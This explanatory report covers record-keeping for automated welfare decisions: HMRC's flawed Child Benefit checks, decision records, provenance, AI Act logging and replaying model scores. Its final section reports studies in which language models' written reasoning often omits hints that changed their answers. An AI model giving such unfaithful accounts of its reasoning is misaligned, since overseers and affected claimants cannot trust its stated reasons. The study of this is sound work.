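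The agreement between the departments was too vague to rule out a five-year search. Its published text describes the Home Office looking for people who left "without return within a specific period" but doesn't specify the period, and the National Audit Office reports that the five-year search was consistent with the agreement. But the Home Office returned a departure date with every match, so sorting the first file by date would probably have exposed the change. The Detail reported that some parents got letters about holidays from three years earlier.

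HMRC's internal auditors found in December 2025 that the scheme had no senior responsible owner, the one official who answers for the whole project. No forum was responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine use, and nobody had formally assessed the risk of dropping the upfront check. HMRC told the National Audit Office that working-level staff had felt empowered to make such decisions. HMRC reviewed its data protection impact assessment in June 2025, a few weeks after the workshop. In the assessment documents described in The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, officials rated the risk of wrong flags as "remote" and "tolerable".

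The data-sharing board might have objected to the planned changes, but it did not know about them. HMRC had to report changes to the board only during the pilot. It did not mention the planned changes before the final approval in July 2025, because it regarded what happened after the data transfer as its own business. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes. HMRC may have been within the rules, but the board had approved the scheme based on results that the payroll check had helped to produce. *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025), the entry in the public Digital Economy Act register, notes only that the pilot is "now continued as Business as Usual".

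Without a dated record of the decision, the official explanation kept changing. On 7 November 2025 the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament that the check had been "inadvertently omitted". Twelve days later, the reason given in an answer published by UK Parliament (2025) was "to streamline the process". In January, Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, said HMRC had removed the check "at an operational level". The staffing problem appeared in the audit in June.

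### The suspensions and the repairs

The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week and reached more than 5,000 a week in late October. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in total and suspended payment in every case. One woman lost her benefit over a flight she had missed because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Another had never taken the trip to Norway that appeared in her record.

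HMRC's routine figures gave little warning. HMRC counted ineligible claimants and money saved, but it had complaint numbers only for Child Benefit checks as a whole, and these did not rise. By mid-October, growing numbers of claimants were phoning, and journalists and MPs were asking questions.

At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It trained the new staff to run a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. Claimants could now confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents, and they got four more weeks to reply. HMRC also apologised and offered compensation to people who could show a loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people.

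The missing payroll check explains only part of the harm. A later payroll check cleared 5,327 (38%) of the 14,156 people whom HMRC had suspended and then found eligible. The original check was stricter and would probably have cleared fewer. The other 8,829 would have lost their payments even with the check, because HMRC suspended payments before asking claimants to respond, as it had in the pilot. The more important fix therefore came in March 2026, when HMRC restarted the scheme and gave people a month to respond before suspending payments. It also restored the upfront check, added ferry and rail data, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland.

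HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had assumed for the year. Most of the £60 million seems to be money that HMRC expects not to pay in future. Divided among about 9,500 ineligible claims, it comes to £6,300 each, or roughly 2.7 years of Child Benefit for two children. The estimate is also gross, and HMRC had not yet worked out what the repairs cost.

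### One scheme, many percentages

The National Audit Office published the counts needed to compare the two stages. The last three rows give percentages calculated from those counts.

| | Pilot | First rollout, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
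| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |
| Ineligible, as a share of all matches | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches left after the payroll check | 61% | 49% |
| Eligible, as a share of people suspended | 39% | 59% |

HMRC's 61% for the pilot excludes people the payroll check had already cleared. Dividing the same 2,245 people by all 4,183 matches gives 54%. In the rollout nobody was cleared before the enquiry, so the usual figure of 38% includes everyone. Comparing 61% with 38% gives a fall of 23 points, but on a consistent basis the fall is 16 or 12 points. The audit also gives the payroll check's share as both 12% and 13%, depending on whether the total includes the 79 people removed by other checks.

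Part of the remaining fall may have happened because eligibility became easier to prove. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, and may have wrongly cut off some who were entitled.

The pilot's non-compliance figure had fallen over time. In November 2025 Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC had found nearly three-quarters of the 3,656 people non-compliant and 933 eligible. The number eligible later rose to 1,411. Successful appeals probably explain most of the increase, since The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. Ministers were still using the higher non-compliance figure to reassure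 people that most of the suspensions were correct.

Press reports erred in the opposite direction. The Detail wrote that only 4.3% of the suspended families (1,019 of 23,794) were claiming wrongly. The arithmetic was right, but thousands of cases were still open, and HMRC was closing the easy ones first. A pay record or a telephone call could clear someone in minutes, whereas most findings of ineligibility came in January and February. According to monthly figures that HMRC's chief executive sent to Parliament (Marks, 2026), the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February and had settled at 39% by July.

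HMRC's counts were also wrong for a while. In January 2026 it told MPs that at least 71% of the people whose Child Benefit it had suspended were eligible. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC then discovered that it had included cases it had screened but never opened. The correction raised the number of Northern Ireland claimants from 346 to about 800. The final count there was 826, of whom 744 (90%) were eligible.

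The National Audit Office added to the confusion by stating in its press release that HMRC suspended "over 8000" eligible claimants, a figure Dunton (2026) repeated in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. That figure excludes the 5,327 people cleared by the late payroll check, who had also lost their payments.

The share of closed cases found ineligible has hardly changed since the restart. Marks wrote in September 2026 that it was almost half, compared with 39% in the first rollout, but the payroll check now comes first again, so the new figure should be compared with the 49% in the table. The share may still rise, since HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases and the early ones tend to be the easy ones. The restarted scheme is still much kinder to the people it wrongly flags, because they can keep their money while they answer.

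### A one-page record of the change

Participants in the May 2025 workshop could have recorded their decision on one page. The version below uses the pilot counts that HMRC was still giving Parliament that November, so it does not rely on knowledge of later appeals.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, replacing the version tested in the pilot |
| Change | The payroll check moves from before the suspension to the end of the enquiry |
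| Reason | Experienced staff are not available in time |
| What the old step was for | The travel data include cancelled trips and miss returns by ferry, rail and land. The check protects people who have an employer. |
| Expected effect | For every 1,000 matches, 349 eligible people lose their payments, up from 223 |
| Groups at most risk | Northern Ireland: 101 of 129 flags in the pilot were wrong |
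| Decisions that relied on the old step | Immediate suspension, the data-sharing board's approval |
| Other settings | Absence of 12 weeks: same as pilot. Air travel only: same as pilot. Search period of 12 months: Home Office to confirm. |
| Alternatives | Wait for the staff, or write to people before suspending them |
| Test before expanding | Telephone 100 of the first 400 people, chosen at random. Stop if more than 35 are eligible. |
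| People to tell | The data-sharing board, the Home Office, Advice NI |
| Decision | Name of the responsible owner, signature, date |

In the pilot, 933 of the 4,183 matches (223 in every 1,000) were people who lost their payments despite being eligible. The payroll check protected another 527 (126 in every 1,000) from the same error. Removing the check is expected to increase the number of people wrongly cut off by more than half.

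Even this would have been too optimistic, since the real figure in the rollout was 595. The page might not have stopped the launch, because HMRC had promised the Treasury large savings and somebody could have signed it anyway. But HMRC would have had to find an owner to sign it, and whoever filled in the row on other settings would have had to ask the Home Office how far back it was searching.

A sensible rule is to require a page like this whenever a change could affect who gets flagged or what happens to them next, but not for minor corrections such as typing errors. The agreement between HMRC and the Home Office uses a different test. It lets the departments make technical changes for efficiency without a formal review, as long as the overall purpose stays the same, and add them to the agreement at the annual review. But extending a search period from one year to five could change who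 gets flagged without changing the purpose.

The data-sharing board now asks departments once a year whether they have changed anything. That is an improvement, but the first rollout caused harm within three months, so the page needs to reach the board before the change takes effect. Marks told Parliament that savings would fall short of the original £350 million and that HMRC was considering another change to make up some of the difference, a longer search period with a safeguard for absences that predate the claim.

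## Writing the record of a single decision

The system file and the change log cover everyone a program might flag. They don't show why a clerk stopped one woman's child allowance on 9 June, so the office also needs a decision record, which covers one decision about one person. Two ideas from the same group of Cambridge researchers can help the office decide what to include. Reviewability concerns what to write down at each stage of the work, and decision provenance involves tracing the data from one organisation to the next.

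### Reviewability and decision provenance

Cobbe and colleagues proposed reviewability because a regulator often learns too little about the process around a model from an explanation of the model itself. They divide that process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask which records a reviewer would need from each stage. In the invented case, the commissioning records would include the agreement to share flight data, and the model-building records would include the test results. The decision-making records would include the score of 83 and the clerk's suspension. The investigation records would include whatever the office finds when the woman complains, and whether it looked for other ferry passengers. The mistake in her case was made during commissioning, when nobody asked about ferries.

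Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to future guidance. Their approach also requires a reviewer to gather documents from several stages, which is practical for an auditor but not for a claimant who has rent to pay.

The data in her case also pass through several organisations. An airline sends passenger details to the border agency, which sends a file to the benefits office. The benefits office enters "suspended, abroad" in a shared database, where a housing office reads it. Each organisation may keep good logs of its own part, yet nobody may be able to follow the whole chain. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed recording the links: who supplied the data, when, on what legal basis and under what conditions, what each recipient did with them, and which later decisions relied on the result. They compare this to how manufacturers track parts through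 a supply chain.

An investigator can trace the chain back from the suspension to a passenger file that omits ferries. The benefits office can also trace it forward and see that the housing office received the entry. If the woman sends in her ferry ticket and gets her allowance back, somebody still has to tell the housing office, and without a forward trace nobody may remember to. The data can also carry labels that state conditions on their use. If the border agency supplied the file only for checking benefit claims, the housing office should be able to see that. Singh and colleagues suggest that software could act on such labels, for example by refusing data that have passed an expiry date.

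Decision provenance was presented as a concept that still needed research. It also depends on cooperation, because one organisation that keeps no record of its step breaks the chain of records for everyone after it.

### A small example in PROV

Organisations can only link their records if they describe events in the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a vocabulary for this. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a score. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

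The woman's suspension takes seven lines:

```
used(scoring, flightFile, -)
wasGeneratedBy(score83, scoring, -)
used(suspending, score83, -)
used(suspending, wageSearch, -)
wasGeneratedBy(suspension, suspending, -)
wasAssociatedWith(suspending, clerk4417, staffRule7)
actedOnBehalfOf(clerk4417, benefitsOffice)
```

The scoring run generated the score from the flight file. The clerk then used the score and a search of the wage register to produce the suspension, following staff rule 7 and acting for the benefits office. In PROV, a "plan" is a rule or procedure that somebody follows. Each dash marks where the office could enter a time.

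With thousands of such records in a database, the office could list every suspension that used a particular flight file, which it would need to do if the file turned out to be faulty. PROV also treats each revision of a file as a new entity, so a corrected flight file doesn't replace the one used in the June decision.

PROV leaves some important choices to the office. It allows software to be an agent, so a record that names only the matching program, and no person, is valid. It also has no standard terms for what a suspension does not prove or where to appeal against it.

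### Ten questions and a complete record

Brandes tries to supply the format that Cobbe and colleagues did not specify. Brandes wants a reader to be able to understand the decision from one record and the items it cites. The ten questions serve the four uses of a record, which Brandes labels explain, bound (know how far anyone may rely on the decision), re-derive and challenge.

Brandes reserves such a record for "unsettled" matters, those that officials cannot decide by checking the facts or mechanically applying an agreed rule. An ordinary log entry would be enough when an allowance ends because a child has reached the age limit. But officials who believe that a missing return flight proves emigration could wrongly treat the matter as settled and keep only a log. It is safer to treat every inference about a person as unsettled, since by definition nobody has observed the inferred fact.

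Here is a complete record of the invented suspension. The law and the staff rule in it are invented too.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Who or what asserted what? | The matching program, version 1.0, produced the inference "has left the country" at 02.14 on 9 June, with a score of 83. |
| 2. Why was the matter unsettled? | A missing return flight can mean that she stayed abroad or that she came home by ferry. Nobody has asked her. |
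| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | The border agency's file of 8 June, with a flight out on 3 March and none back. The wage register, which the clerk searched at 10.02, with no employer listed. |
| 4. Who decided? | Clerk 4417, residence team. The program can flag a case but cannot suspend a payment. |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Section 14 says the office "may" suspend the allowance while it checks residence. Staff rule 7 requires a score above 70, an apparent absence of more than 12 weeks, and no local wages since departure. Her score is 83, the apparent absence is 14 weeks, and the register lists no wages. |
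| 6. What is the result, and where and how long does it hold? | A suspension of the child allowance, and of nothing else, from 10.03 on 9 June until 9 August at the latest. |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | That she has emigrated, that she hid anything, or that she owes money. |
| 8. What must stay true for the result to hold? | Nothing places her in the country after 3 March. If such evidence arrives, the residence team must lift the suspension that day. |
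| 9. Can somebody repeat the decision? | The score, yes, from program version 1.0 and the input files stored under 0609-A. The clerk's choice to suspend her before writing to her was a judgement, which no program can repeat. |
| 10. How can she challenge it? | By phone or letter to the residence team at any time, or by appeal to the tribunal until 9 July, on the ground that she is in the country, that the flight data concern somebody else, or that the clerk misapplied rule 7. |

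The clerk would not have to type all this. Software can fill in the score, the times, the file numbers and the text about appeals, which is the same for everyone. The clerk would mostly have to enter the wage search and the choice to suspend. The office should complete the record when the clerk decides, because a later reader can't tell whether reasons written afterwards are an honest reconstruction or an excuse.

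### Deleting one answer at a time

Brandes defends the list with a removal test, leaving one of the ten questions blank in an otherwise complete record to see which use of the record fails. The last column below follows Brandes, and the examples apply the test to the woman's record.

| Deleted answer | What goes wrong | Uses that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | A reader cannot tell whether the office thinks she emigrated or never lived at her address. | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
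| 2. Why unsettled | The missing flight looks like proof, and other offices trust it too much. | Explain, bound |
| 3. Material | She does not learn that the problem is a flight, so she does not send the ferry ticket. | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4. Decider | The tribunal cannot check whether somebody with the power to suspend her did so. | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Rule | Nobody knows whether 83 is high or whether 14 weeks is long enough. | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
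| 6. Result | Nobody knows which payments stop, or for how long. | All four |
| 7. Limits | The debt team treats the suspension as a finding of fraud and asks for money back. | Bound |
| 8. Conditions | A hospital letter shows she was in the country in April, but the clerk who opens it does not know that it ends the suspension. | Bound, challenge |
| 9. Repeatability | An auditor reruns the program, gets 83 again, and thinks this repeats the whole decision. | Re-derive |
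| 10. Route | She knows the office is wrong but not whom to tell, or by when. | Challenge |

Some deletions do more damage than others. An attentive lawyer could reconstruct the conditions in row 8 from the rule and the evidence, and might guess from "air passenger file" why the matter was unsettled, but no reader could guess the appeal deadline. The removal test therefore supports some questions better than others, and its result depends on the reader. Brandes concedes that the test is not proof, that other lists of questions might work, and that nobody has tested whether people use such records better than ordinary ones.

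Real forms leave out some of these answers. Brandes applied the ten questions to the format of the EU's public database of platforms' content restrictions. Its fields cover four questions fully and two partly, but none covers why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. None of the 25 statements Brandes sampled from the database included a way to challenge the restriction in its free text either. EU law requires platforms to tell affected users about redress, but Brandes did not examine the notices users received.

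A benefits office could easily create the same split by sending the woman a letter with an appeal deadline while the housing office sees a database entry without one. The housing office needs rows 6, 7 and 8, even though it doesn't need to know how she can appeal. An office can easily drop those rows when it shortens the record for sharing.

### Complete, useful, true and right

A record can have an entry in all ten rows and still be bad. Brandes distinguishes between conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits. Conformance means that the record has the right form, with every field filled in and no contradictions between dates or names, which software can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Please contact the responsible team" fills row 10 but doesn't help someone who doesn't know which team that is, and only a reader would notice the problem. Fidelity means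 that the record is true. Merits concern whether the decision was right. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is adequate and true, even if the decision was wrong.

The record above is sufficient in this sense, every entry is accurate, and the clerk followed the rule, but the decision was still wrong because the woman was at home all along. A tribunal can find the error quickly because row 2 mentions ferries and row 3 shows that nobody looked for one. A good record does not justify the decision, and may be the best evidence against it.

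Other mistakes show up when a reader works through the rule. Suppose row 3 gave the departure date as 3 April. The apparent absence on 9 June would then be 67 days, but rule 7 requires more than twelve weeks (84 days). A reader who counted the days would notice the error, which a general check for blank fields or impossible dates would miss.

Rereading a record does not reveal a false entry. Suppose the clerk never opened the wage register and the form inserted "no employer listed" by default. The register's access log would show that no search took place at 10.02, provided the clerk cannot edit that log. Checking whether a record is accurate therefore requires a source that the decision-maker did not write.

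Brandes also tested what automatic checks can catch, using three invented records, about a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph, and a change in a clinical trial's registry entry. Brandes made 164 copies from these records, each with a single defect.

| Defect | Copies | Rejected by the format's standard check |
|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is blank | 60 | 0 |
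| A field specific to the subject is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other | 30 | 0 |

Three further checks that Brandes wrote caught the remaining 113 defects. Brandes wrote the original records, the defects and the checks, and deliberately built those 113 defects so that the standard check would accept them. Brandes acknowledges this in the paper. The totals therefore don't show that standard checks miss two-thirds of errors, and they don't measure how often real records go wrong.

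Some of the smaller findings don't depend on a sample. Brandes emptied a record as far as the format allowed, and it passed the standard check with all 19 answer fields blank. Five example records that came with Brandes's own format passed every check, although they all used the same wording about how to challenge a decision, and the decisions ranged from a dispute over a label to the admission of a piece of software. The real platform statements had similar problems. One had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. In another, the platform explained that it had copied a date from elsewhere to be able to upload the form.

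Staff may therefore fill in a compulsory field without answering the question. Software can reject blanks, but somebody should also read a random sample of records each month and compare a few with logs from other systems. Software can help with the reading by flagging sentences that recur in hundreds of cases. Such repetition is fine in row 10, but if row 2 has the same wording in every case, staff are probably filling it in without thinking.

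### Recording what the clerk never saw

The ten questions can fail to reveal that the office had the information it needed in its own files. Suppose the woman had emailed the benefits office on 20 March to say that she was home again. The clerk's screen shows only messages from the past 60 days, and by 9 June the email is 81 days old. Row 3 lists the material that the decision rested on, so it can be complete and true without mentioning the email.

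*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that much of the real power in an administration lies with whoever selects what the decision-maker sees. Where software does the selecting, Niu wants auditors to be able to inspect "negative provenance", which is what the system found but left out. For welfare decisions, the system would list the sources it included, those it retrieved but excluded or gave less weight, and those it cut short, each with a standard reason code.

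In the woman's case, the addition might look like this.

| Material the clerk did not see | Reason |
|---|---|
| Email from the claimant, 20 March | Older than 60 days |
| Last page of a phone note, 2 April | Summary had reached its length limit |
| Ferry passenger lists | Never requested, because the office has no agreement with the ferry companies |

Software can write the first two rows, since it handled both items. The office has to copy the last row from the list of known data defects in the system file, because logs don't record searches that nobody made. That row would be the same in every case, but it belongs in the record because a tribunal may never see the system file.

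The second row will matter more as offices use language models to summarize case files, because a clerk who reads a fluent summary has no reason to suspect that a page is missing.

This filtering may be the hardest part for outsiders to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the code that the social network X published for its recommendation system, tracing each decision back from the user's timeline. They found 13 points where the trail ended in a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the least inspectable. A benefits office has different software and duties, but it too could publish its scoring formula while leaving the 60-day rule in an unpublished settings file.

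Niu proposes negative provenance as a design and did not test it in a welfare office. The list could get very long, and it might preserve private material that the office had good reason to ignore. Recording only each document's type, date and reason code would limit both problems. These short entries also make patterns visible. If "older than 60 days" keeps appearing in suspensions that the tribunal overturns, the office should change that setting.

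### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet bind benefits offices, is the best-known legal duty to log what an AI system does. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and to monitor it after it goes on the market. They must also let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

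These purposes concern the system as a whole, and logs can serve them well. A log that stored the search period of every run would have shown HMRC's five-year search on the first day. But the article doesn't list the search period or any other setting as something to log.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a benefits system to log who checked its results, even though they can lead to someone losing their rent money.

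Suppose the child-allowance program counts as AI and has a typical log. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, such logs usually cover events like inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors. The office would have row 1 of the woman's record, the flight data in row 3, and what it needs to repeat the score in row 9. It would have the clerk's name only if the clerk worked inside the logged system. The rest of the record falls outside the log: why the matter was unsettled, which legal rule the clerk applied, how long the suspension lasts, what it doesn't prove, what would end it, and where to appeal. Article 12 also doesn't mention material that the system left out.

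*Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the narrower legal point that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still fail to show that a person could oversee the decision, which is the subject of Article 14.

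Article 12 belongs to a law that regulates AI largely as a product, and its logs mainly serve the companies and authorities that monitor that product. An office that treats the log as its decision record is using it for a different purpose, so it would be unfair to call the mismatch a drafting error. The log is still useful alongside the decision record because software generates it independently of what the clerk later claims. For example, a log entry for 10.02 can confirm or contradict row 3.

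The log is harder to keep complete when several AI systems share the work. One might collect the woman's documents, another summarise them, and a third recommend a suspension. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a standard set of fields for each decision, but acknowledges that in these cases no single log contains the whole decision. The office would need a shared case number that every system attaches to its entries, much like the links in PROV.

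Some of these systems may belong to a supplier. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) was written for hiring, but one of its items applies equally well to a benefits office. It covers whether the logs record each request to an outside AI component, the response, and the version that produced it. A supplier can replace a model without changing its name, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds that the Act points towards some way of attesting the model version but does not define one. Until a method is defined, the office has to write a requirement to attest the version into the supplier's contract.

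## Making an inference repeatable

According to the record of the woman's suspension, an auditor can reproduce her score of 83 by running version 1.0 of the program on the stored input files. This test, called a replay, checks whether the recorded version of a system produces the same output from the recorded inputs. If the auditor gets 83 again, the office probably recorded the right version and data. A different score, such as 61, would mean that either the record is wrong or the program doesn't behave the same way every time.

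Investigators also have to replay an inference before testing it with changed facts. An investigator who wants to know how a ferry ticket would have affected the score must first check that the program still gives 83 without one. A successful replay doesn't show that the inference is true.

### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated teachers partly by a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting score to give the teacher one of five ratings. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

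Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) says that SAS treated its software as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores, and that any teacher who tried to recalculate one would fail. The teachers' expert also failed, despite seeing far more of the code than a teacher could.

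The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score alone. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to redo the analysis for the whole district, and that might change everybody else's score. The judge concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them.

The judge cited as precedent the case of two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over urine tests. An appeals court had ruled the dismissals unfair because the samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The school district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". The judge answered that the scores had two decimal places and that an error of 0.01 could change a teacher's rating.

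In May 2017 the judge allowed only the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, dismissing the others because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The two sides settled that year, so no trial tested the claim. The teachers' union AFT said the settlement ended dismissals based on these scores in practice, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The judge had not ordered SAS to reveal anything. The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair procedure, the agency has to give up the policy and the company can keep its secret.

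### What to save

The list of things to save gets longer as systems get more complicated.

| | Matching rule | Statistical score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Code version, search period and other settings | The fitted model, the code that prepares the data, software versions | Exact model version, the software and hardware that ran it, numerical precision |
| Inputs | Both lists as they stood that day | The person's values, how the program filled gaps, any comparison group | Full prompt, retrieved documents in order, tool outputs |
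| Details of the run | Date | Date, rounding, threshold | Date, sampling settings, threshold |
| What a replay should give | The same matches | The same score after rounding | A similar score, or the same one with special software |

Repeating an inference requires the date it was made, which is easy to forget. On 9 June the woman appeared to have been abroad for 14 weeks. If an auditor runs the same rule on the same files on 1 September, and the program counts up to the current day, the result will be 26 weeks. The auditor also needs the lists as they stood on 9 June, without any corrections made over the summer.

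A statistical score is often hard to repeat because of how the data was prepared. If the program replaces a missing income with the average income of all claimants, and that average changes every month, the office has to save June's average to be able to repeat a June score. Houston's teacher scores are the extreme case, since every score depended on every other score. A district can hardly give each teacher all its students' results, but it could let an independent expert repeat the whole calculation.

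Suppose the benefits office replaces its program with a language model that reads the case file and estimates the probability that the claimant has left the country. Before the model runs, other software assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the claimant's letters and the results of any searches. The office needs to save the prompt exactly as the model received it, because the template doesn't show which letters were included or where the software cut them short. If the model then looks something up in the wage register, the office needs to save the answer too. An auditor repeating the inference gives the model this saved answer, since the register may have changed.

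*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of requests handled together all affected how well results repeated. Storing numbers more precisely, in 32 bits instead of 16, removed most of the variation.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random. If the "temperature" setting is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Fixing the "seed", the number that starts the random number generator, makes the software repeat the same draws.

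These two settings are not enough to get the same result twice, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes this as a common assumption. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 and rounds to 1,000, then adds another 0.4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

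A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, and with it the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays this explanation, which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave in 2025. The arithmetic may repeat perfectly for a given batch, but users don't choose their batch, so a claimant's score can depend slightly on how busy the server was. The effect can grow in a longer text, because when two tokens almost tie, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different word.

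Engineers can fix this with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software and got 1,000 identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 62%, which the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced to about 34%. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several other schemes, all for text models.

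*LLM-42* (2026) argues that repeatable software is a poor fit for busy services. In its test, a single request that needed exact repetition slowed down every other request in the batch, and total output fell by 56%. It proposes running the fast software first, then checking the result and redoing whatever doesn't match. The slowdown matters less for a benefits office, which could run a few thousand cases overnight. But the office must use the repeatable software for the original decision, because if it switches the software on only when somebody appeals, it can't reproduce a score from an ordinary batch.

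### A score of 0.703 and a threshold of 0.70

Suppose the office didn't do that, and its language model gives a claimant a score of 0.703. The threshold for flagging is 0.70, so the office flags him and a clerk suspends his allowance. He appeals, and an auditor runs the saved version of the model on the saved inputs and gets 0.698, which is too low to have flagged him.

The two numbers could differ because the office recorded the wrong version, because somebody tampered with the file, or because of ordinary variation. To find out which, the auditor runs the same inputs 20 times, and does the same for a second claimant whose score was 0.830. The results here are invented.

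| | First claimant | Second claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the decision | 0.703 | 0.830 |
| Distance to the threshold | 0.003 | 0.130 |
| Average of 20 runs | 0.7005 | 0.829 |
| Standard deviation | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Runs above the threshold | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from the average. With a standard deviation of 0.004, a gap of 0.005 between two runs is unremarkable and doesn't suggest tampering. But a replay score of 0.610 would be more than 20 standard deviations below the original, and the auditor should look for a missing document or a different model.

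The first claimant lost his allowance on a nearly even chance. Even the average of his 20 runs doesn't settle which side of the threshold he belongs on, because it is only 0.0005 from the threshold and its standard error is about 0.0009 (0.004 divided by the square root of 20). The second claimant is more than 30 standard deviations from the threshold, so any rerun would flag her again.

The decision record should include the score's distance from the threshold and the spread of scores over repeated runs. The office can measure the spread when it makes the decision, at least for scores near the threshold. It could also require that a score within three standard deviations of the threshold, here 0.012, lead to a letter and never directly to a suspension. It should fix the number of runs in advance and save every result. Otherwise a clerk who wants a flag could rerun the model until one appeared.

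### When the supplier retires the model

Replaying a decision requires access to the model that made it. If the office rents a model that runs on the supplier's computers, it never holds a copy, and once the supplier withdraws that version, nobody outside the company can replay the decision. A newer model might reassess the claimant's case and give 0.55 or 0.90, but neither score would show whether the old model produced the original 0.703.

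The safest option is a model whose files the office can download and keep. If the office prefers a hosted model, the contract could require the supplier to keep the version available for as long as people can appeal, or to deposit a copy with a third party who can run it. At a minimum, the supplier should give notice before it retires a version, so that the office can do the repeated runs for every open case and save the results.

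Replacing a model can also change the rule that the office is in effect applying. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each model, including its versions, and that the law define when an update changes enough to amount to amending a rule. The agency would then have to follow the procedure for a new rule. A forced switch to a new model would be an obvious time to check whether the change is that large. The office could start by running both models on the same few hundred old cases and counting how many people move across the threshold.

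### The model's own reasons

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Experiments suggest that an office should not file this text as the reasons for a decision, even though it reads like an official's explanation, because it may not reflect what drove the output.

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the answer changes, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

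When the hint appealed to the user's own opinion, the models acknowledged it in only 53.9% of cases. A clerk who types "this looks like another one who has emigrated" into the prompt could therefore influence the score without any sign of it in the reasoning.

These percentages are rough, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may simply be too short to include it, and a keyword count can't show which explanation is right. Either way, an office that keeps only the final answer loses most of the acknowledgements.

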